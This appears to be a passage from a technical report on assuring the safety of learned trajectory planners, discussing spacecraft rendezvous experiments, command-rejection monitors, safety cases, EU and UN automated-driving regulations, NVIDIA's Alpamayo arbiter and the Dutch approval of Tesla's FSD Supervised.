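The headline claim, that over 90% of trajectories agree with the command, holds for five of the six manoeuvres under the loose test but only for the fast pass under the strict test. The difference matters at these distances because a spacecraft told to hold 35 metres from the target passes the loose test on distance anywhere between 20 and 50 metres, and 20 metres is inside the forbidden sphere. The safety constraint would prevent that error, but it would not lower the score. In the fly-by, the strict test is hard to pass because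 the relative orbit changes quickly near the waypoint.

### Safe trajectories that ignore the command

Every fly-by run converged, but by the strict test 88% did not do what the operator had asked. The request is not one of the constraints, so convergence is not evidence that a run fulfilled it.

The last two columns of the table show results without the closeness term, when SCP started from the same proposals but minimised only fuel. In three manoeuvres it never produced a correct trajectory. In a second simulation, a small vehicle had to pass obstacles on the left, on the right or through the centre, either fast or slowly. With fuel as the only objective, SCP converged in about 99% of runs or more, but the vehicle followed none of the fast commands, 14% of the slow left ones, 17% of the slow right ones and all of the slow central ones. The slow central route used the least fuel, so the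 vehicle took roughly that route whatever the command. With the closeness term, it followed 95% to 100% of commands.

The closeness term also preserves the model's mistakes. In the orbital test, SCP takes the end point of the trajectory from the transformer and treats it as a hard constraint. If the transformer gets the end point wrong, the optimiser will find a safe trajectory to that wrong point.

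A mistake in the training labels would be even harder to notice. The published definitions of the two departure manoeuvres appear to have their directions swapped. The one labelled as leaving ahead of the target ends 120 metres behind it, and the other ends 120 metres ahead. This may be just a misprint. But if the training data contained the same swap, the model would have learned it, SCP would have converged and the trajectory would have passed the accuracy test, because the test uses the same definitions. An operator looking at a plot of the trajectory would probably notice the swap.

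### Rejecting unfamiliar commands

SAGES also has a monitor that examines the command before anyone relies on the trajectory. A language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, ê. For each of the six manoeuvres b, the monitor knows the average ē(b) of the training commands and their covariance Σ(b), which describes how they vary. It computes

d(b) = (ê − ē(b))ᵀ Σ(b)⁻¹ (ê − ē(b))

The monitor uses a squared distance that gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training commands varied little. It assigns the command to the nearest manoeuvre and rejects the command if its distance to that manoeuvre exceeds a threshold.

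Takubo and colleagues mixed 2,000 legitimate spacecraft commands with unfamiliar ones built from 200 templates. Each unfamiliar command was either to collide with the target or to grasp it and stop its tumbling. The monitor rejected all the unfamiliar commands and classified the legitimate ones almost perfectly.

The foreign commands were easy to recognise because they came from only two manoeuvres, neither of which resembles the six permitted ones. A harder test would change one detail of a familiar command, such as telling the spacecraft to hold at 10 metres, which is inside the forbidden sphere. The wording would nearly match a legitimate command, so the distance between them could well be small. SCP would still keep the spacecraft out of the sphere, but the operator would get no warning that the trajectory was not the one requested.

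The monitor is needed because the model generalises poorly. Takubo and colleagues found that performance fell rapidly when they asked for manoeuvres outside the six, and they think the model learns each manoeuvre as a single unit that it can't take apart and recombine. They suggest that a simpler design may be practical in such cases. Software would match the command to one of the known manoeuvres and pass its number to ART. The operator could then confirm the choice before the spacecraft moves, which would catch a misread command with almost no extra effort.

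### On the laboratory table

The hardware test used a vehicle that floats almost without friction on a granite table and steers with eight gas thrusters. The transformer took two to three seconds to propose a trajectory, and SCP took another five to eight. A simple feedback controller then followed the finished trajectory. In the two runs that Takubo and colleagues describe in detail, the vehicle passed slowly on the left in one and quickly on the right in the other, as commanded.

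In the quick run, the vehicle nearly stopped after about 33 seconds, although a "fast" trajectory is supposed to reach the goal within 30. It may have been close enough to the goal by then, but its speed clearly differed from the plan. Takubo and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to errors in the vehicle model and to the controller's damping. The orbital simulation left out navigation errors and misaligned thrusters, so its safety results apply only to the planned trajectory.

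### When the solver finds nothing

In the approach-and-hold manoeuvre, SCP failed to converge in 6% of runs. The fallback after such a failure depends on the machine. A Mars rover can stay parked, and an Astrobee that receives no new plan can hold its position or wait for an operator. A spacecraft near a satellite keeps moving even with its thrusters off, so doing nothing is safe only if someone has planned for it.

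The drift requirement in SAGES gives the spacecraft a temporary fallback. If the solver fails on a new command while the spacecraft is following a verified trajectory, the spacecraft can continue on that trajectory, much as Black-Box Simplex keeps its last verified plan, or it can stop firing its thrusters and drift. If the equations of motion are accurate, drifting keeps it outside the sphere for at least 92 minutes, which is ample time for another attempt from a different starting guess. After that, the guarantee ends, and the spacecraft needs a new trajectory or a pre-verified manoeuvre that takes it away from the target.

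## What regulators and standards require before deployment

NASA's engineers could decide for themselves whether a route was good enough for their rover, but a carmaker has to convince a public authority that its vehicle is safe for other people. The authority rarely has the time or data to repeat all the carmaker's tests, so regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, a document that explains why the evidence justifies letting the vehicle drive.

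### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the shuttle can stop before it reaches any pedestrian it has detected". The evidence might be 200 braking tests. The argument is the reason those tests support the claim, for example that the shuttle had worn brakes and a full load.

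Suppose a generative planner drives a shuttle bus along a fixed city route. The main claim is that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk on this route in the stated weather. It depends on several narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle recognises when it has left its permitted conditions | Tests under changed conditions, novelty detector's record | Black ice that looks like a wet road |
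| Engineers know which kinds of plan are new | Comparison of plans with the training data | A familiar plan in an unfamiliar situation |
| No plan reaches the controls unless the shuttle can still stop in time | Proof of the runtime check | Brakes weaker than the proof assumes |
| The sensors detect the people the check has to protect | Recorded drives with labelled pedestrians | Low sun that blinds every camera at once |
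| The remaining dangerous situations are rare | Search for failures in simulation | A kind of failure the search never generates |
| The fallback works when the check rejects a plan | Physical stops along the route | A stop on a tram line |
| The operator will find and stop any fault that gets past the other checks | Reports from service, a rehearsed shutdown | A month's delay before anyone reads the reports |

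The last column is the most useful to an assessor because it shows where to look for mistakes. The hardest claim to support is that the rows together cover every important hazard, which no single test can show.

### EU Regulation 2022/1426

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of vehicles that drive without human supervision in a predefined area, on a predefined route or in a car park. The Commission has since amended it, and the consolidated version dates from March 2026, so some details of the 2022 text may have changed.

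The manufacturer defines the operational design domain, and the vehicle must recognise the domain's limits, including those on rain, fog, light and road markings. When the vehicle reaches a limit, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, stopping in the safest place possible, normally without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared.

The regulation also lists traffic scenarios that the vehicle must handle. At up to 60 kilometres per hour, it must avoid a visible pedestrian who crosses at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, it must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 kilometres per hour. When another vehicle cuts in, it must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

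t = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the speed at which the gap closes, β the braking deceleration, ρ the reaction time and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. The regulation's assumed values for an ordinary car are β = 6 metres per second squared, ρ = 0.1 seconds and τ = 0.3 seconds. If the gap closes at 60 kilometres per hour, or 16.7 metres per second, t is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, equivalent to a gap of about 27 metres.

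Slow planners can take longer to react than the regulation assumes. PC-Diffuser makes two plans per second, so up to half a second could pass before a new plan accounts for the other car. The gap between the cars would then shrink by up to 6.7 metres more than the regulation assumes. A car with such a planner would need a faster component that can brake on its own.

The requirement also applies in all weather. If a slippery road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, t rises to 3.03 seconds. The manufacturer would have to exclude such roads from the domain or make the car drive slowly enough there to meet the original limit.

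The list is a minimum. Manufacturers must create further scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations, and should not limit these scenarios to values already in databases. This matters for a generative planner because its new manoeuvres can lead to situations that human drivers rarely caused.

The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with manually driven vehicles in similar service. A footnote gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Showing that a system meets this limit from road data alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, based on the zero-failure bound, so manufacturers also need other evidence.

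The approval authority assesses the safety concept, audits the manufacturer's safety management and runs selected tests to check the manufacturer's documents. The manufacturer also needs a process for reporting safety data from vehicles in service, and remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) observes that the regulation's scenario tests evaluate the behaviour of the whole system rather than the mechanisms of its components. A manufacturer can therefore use any kind of planner. However, a generative planner's proposals vary, so the authority would need to repeat the tests or require a check that works for every sample.

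### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations consist of two parallel texts to suit different legal systems. EU authorities approve a vehicle type before it can be sold, whereas US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the authority checks them afterwards.

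UN Regulation No 185, the text for countries that require prior approval, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. Connected Automated Driving had expected the process to take only about a month (*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

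Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a stricter standard than matching the average crash rate, which includes crashes caused by drunk and distracted drivers.

The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the parallel draft, adds that authorities may demand audits, demonstrations or more tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a proposal that manufacturers document the scope and limits of every simulation tool they use. The new ISO standard for virtual test environments could help them do this.

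Like the EU, the UN judges the whole system. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said the texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. China's representative described a national regulation based on the same draft but with more detailed provisions.

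Because there are few fixed tests, much depends on whether the assessor can find a weak argument. A proposal to the UN forum, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, noted that approval authorities and their technical services lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. A carmaker could present a detailed but mistaken argument about its training data, and the authority might not know what questions to ask.

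### Standards for cars and aircraft

A driverless car can cause a crash even when every part works as designed, for example when its software misclassifies a white lorry as sky. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. The aim is to make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough and to find as many of the unknown ones as possible. A generative planner adds to the unknown scenarios because its proposals can create new ones. Assessment under the standard covers the vehicle's function as a whole, but the analysis can trace a hazard to a learned component, such as a detector that misses lorries.

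UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires an independently assessed safety case. It lists many topics the case must address, including machine learning and its training data, but sets no pass mark for road tests. The safety case therefore covers both the learned component and the whole product, with the argument for the component forming part of the argument for the product.

ASTM F3269, an aircraft standard, applies the Simplex pattern to functions too complex to verify by conventional means. The evidence mainly has to cover the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, rather than the learned component.

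The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examines the learned component itself. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence that the data represent the intended conditions, that the training process was sound and that the model performs well on separate test data. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, so it would not cover a planner that flew an aircraft with no human able to intervene. EASA proposed its first formal provisions on machine learning in November 2025.

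The two aviation approaches suit different hazards. A monitor can prevent an aircraft from flying into the ground if it has an accurate map and the aircraft's position. If the aircraft relies on a network to recognise a runway, there may be no simpler component that can detect the network's errors, so evidence about the network's training becomes more important.

### Evidence for Alpamayo's arbiter

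At a Japanese industry event in September 2026, Matt Cragun, a product director at NVIDIA, described the company's Alpamayo family of driving models, which places a learned planner alongside a conventional one. According to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on the event, the largest model has 34 billion parameters and can generate explanations of its decisions in words. NVIDIA compresses it to about two billion parameters for use in a car, where a "reasoning stack" and a "classical stack" each propose a trajectory. An arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one.

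The better of two trajectories can still be unsafe, since both could lead to a collision. The arbiter therefore needs an absolute test, such as whether the car can still stop in time, and a third option for when both trajectories fail it.

The arbiter's error rate must also be low. Suppose the learned planner proposes a fatal trajectory once per 1,000 hours, and the target is the EU's indicative one death per ten million hours. The arbiter may then accept at most one in 10,000 of these trajectories. To show this with 95% confidence, an engineer would have to test the arbiter on about 30,000 independent fatal trajectories and see it reject every one. That is feasible only in simulation, so the result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

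Shared errors are harder to detect. If the planner and the arbiter use the same cameras and object detector, both may overlook the same pedestrian. Suppose such errors cause only 1% of the planner's fatal proposals. The arbiter would accept all of those, resulting in one death per 100,000 hours, which is 100 times the target. An engineer would need to test the arbiter on scenes that the planner misread, and preferably give the arbiter a separate sensor.

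Switching between stacks can also be unsafe. If one stack plans to pass a cyclist on the left and the other plans to stop behind the cyclist, each trajectory may be safe from start to finish, but changing from the first to the second halfway through may not be. The arbiter must check the new trajectory from the car's actual position and speed, and must not alternate between the two.

Developers disagree about how much conventional software a car needs. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) quotes Waymo, which uses both conventional and learned software, as saying "End-to-end models aren’t enough to guarantee safety at scale". Vijay Badrinarayanan of Wayve replies that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in situations that nobody foresaw. Siddartha Khastgir, who helped lead the ISO simulation standard, would not call either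 technology safer.

Badrinarayanan's objection is strongest against rules that determine how to drive, because someone would have to write a rule for every situation. An arbiter only has to check whether a proposed trajectory is acceptable. A rule such as "keep enough distance to stop" still works when a mattress falls off a lorry, provided the car detects the mattress. But if the arbiter rejects everything the conventional stack would not have done, the learned planner adds nothing in the unusual situations where it should help most.

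### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised, the first such approval in Europe (Sterling, Roy and Meijer, Reuters, 2026). The software steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and city streets while a human driver supervises. Tesla uses an end-to-end model, which turns camera images directly into driving decisions.

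The main rules for driver assistance are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The EU regulation on driverless vehicles and the new UN one do not apply, because the driver remains responsible.

RDW studied the system for more than 18 months. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW's own testing included over 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, and compared test vehicles using the system with recent Teslas that lacked it. Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

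In April, RDW said the system was safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take over. In an explanation published after a parliamentary debate in June, RDW claimed only that the system was "at least as safe". RDW gave driver monitoring as the reason both times, so the safety argument depends largely on the driver acting as the independent check and the fallback.

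The explanation also reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without a relevant incident. By the zero-failure bound, this rules out rates above one incident per eight million kilometres. Fatal crashes are much rarer than that even with human drivers, so the Dutch record was far too short to assess the risk of death. It also measures drivers and software together, so it doesn't show how often a driver had to prevent a crash.

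The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, disputes the approval. It told the regulator in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system's functions appeared to go beyond even the forthcoming amendments to Regulation 171. In a June letter to ministers, ETSC (2026) asked whether anyone independent had shown that the system improves safety without introducing new risks. It urged them not to recognise the approval until someone other than the manufacturer had publicly answered that question and there was meaningful evidence from Dutch roads.

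ETSC also worries that drivers will rely too much on the system. RDW claims that the system contributes to safety when people use it correctly, but the better the software drives, the less reason they have to pay attention. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman asked the national road safety agency whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. RDW stresses that the European and American software versions are not comparable, which is a good reason not to apply crash rates from one to the other. The sleeping drivers are still a reason to test the European monitoring thoroughly.

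According to Popa, Tesla asked for its European safety file to remain sealed. RDW says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information and that the law limits what it can publish. Without the file, outside experts can't examine the safety argument or look for missing hazards. ETSC (2026) says that the Danish motoring association FDM assessed the system itself and reported a serious error in its behaviour. The Danish road authority still granted provisional approval in June.

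Approval for the whole EU requires a qualified majority in a committee vote, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Prior (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, counted 12 states supporting the system in late November, after Italy's endorsement. Germany's transport minister had also called for fast approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*).

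In early December, the EU had still not reached a decision on Tesla's assisted-driving system. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee had discussed the system at two meetings without voting. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) confirms that the committee might vote at its next meeting, on 15 December. Tesla has meanwhile renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because regulators were concerned about the old name.

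### Testing on public roads

Eriksson argues that European rules move part of the testing onto public roads. Laboratory tests cannot fully verify how an autonomous car will behave among other road users. Regulation 2022/1426 therefore limits where the car may drive and relies on tests of its overall behaviour, road tests, and surveillance after approval. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects of an experiment. The approval process never resolves the uncertainty, and regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after release.

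The statistics support much of this argument, since no affordable test before release can measure a death rate of one in ten million hours. But the regulation requires the authority to find the remaining risk acceptable before the vehicle enters service. A manufacturer should not use public roads to find out whether its car can stop for a pedestrian. Consent is a harder problem, because a cyclist beside a driverless taxi cannot opt out of the risk the way a passenger can by refusing to ride.

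The Tesla case shows the kind of adjustment Eriksson describes, although his article concerns driverless vehicles. The approved software could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved Tesla's request in November to reduce this margin to 10%. Where the limit is 100 kilometres per hour, the change lowers the maximum speed from 150 to 110 and shortens the braking distance by 46%, which RDW could have calculated before the cars were on the road.

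If some faults will appear only in service, a manufacturer can limit the harm by releasing the system in stages. After n hours without a serious crash, the zero-failure bound on a fleet's rate of serious crashes is about 3/n per hour. If the next stage lasts g times as many hours, this bound still allows an average of up to about 3g serious crashes, or six for a stage twice as long and 30 for one ten times as long.

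These are upper limits, and a manufacturer can reduce them by pausing after the first serious crash or by counting near misses, which occur more often. It can also begin with safety drivers, a few vehicles and low speeds. Each stage should add only one or two new conditions, such as night driving, because a clean record in daylight provides little evidence about safety at night.

Staged release works only if the data arrive in time. RDW increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly. At the rate implied by the first 24 million kilometres, the Dutch fleet drives roughly 10 million kilometres a month. If an update introduced a fault that caused one serious crash per million kilometres, about ten such crashes could happen before the next report. Serious events therefore need immediate reports as well.

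### Conditions for release and retraining

Tests and proofs cover only certain conditions, so the system needs a bounded domain and a way to recognise when it is reaching the limits of that domain. Within the domain, a generative planner can still propose something that nobody tested, so an independent check has to examine each proposal before the machine carries it out. The EU regulation explicitly requires a bounded domain, while an independent check is one way for a manufacturer to support its safety concept.

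When a check rejects a plan, the system needs a fallback, which engineers have to test on the real machine. Under the EU's normal braking limit of 4 metres per second squared, a shuttle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres to stop, not counting its reaction time. The route must therefore have enough safe stopping places, and the shuttle must be able to locate them.

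Some faults will get past both the check and the fallback, so the operator must monitor the fleet, and someone must have the authority to stop it. RDW can impose measures on Tesla if the monthly data show a problem. But a software fault can affect thousands of cars at once, and the manufacturer will usually see it first. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan should name the person who decides and state how quickly every vehicle can reach a safe stop.

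Retraining a model may invalidate earlier evidence, and regulators have not settled how much of it a manufacturer must produce again. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that at a UN meeting in 2022, the carmakers' association OICA supported the view that a new version of AI software relevant to an approval needed its own approval. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing manufacturers' processes for data, development, testing and change control instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid the need to re-approve model updates.

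The Dutch proposal would let manufacturers correct faults quickly, which matters when vehicles with a known fault are already on the road. But a sound process can still produce a worse model, as Toyota's trials showed, and an audit of the process might not reveal that the model is worse.

A practical compromise would be to regenerate only the evidence that the update affects. The manufacturer would have to rerun the scenario tests and failure searches, and recalibrate any detector that uses the model's internal signals. Compressing a model counts as an update, so test results for Alpamayo's 34-billion-parameter version don't establish that the two-billion-parameter version in the car is safe.

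The European Commission requires vehicles to record which software version was running at each collision, emergency manoeuvre or system failure, so the manufacturer can compare versions and withdraw an update that performs worse than the version it replaced.
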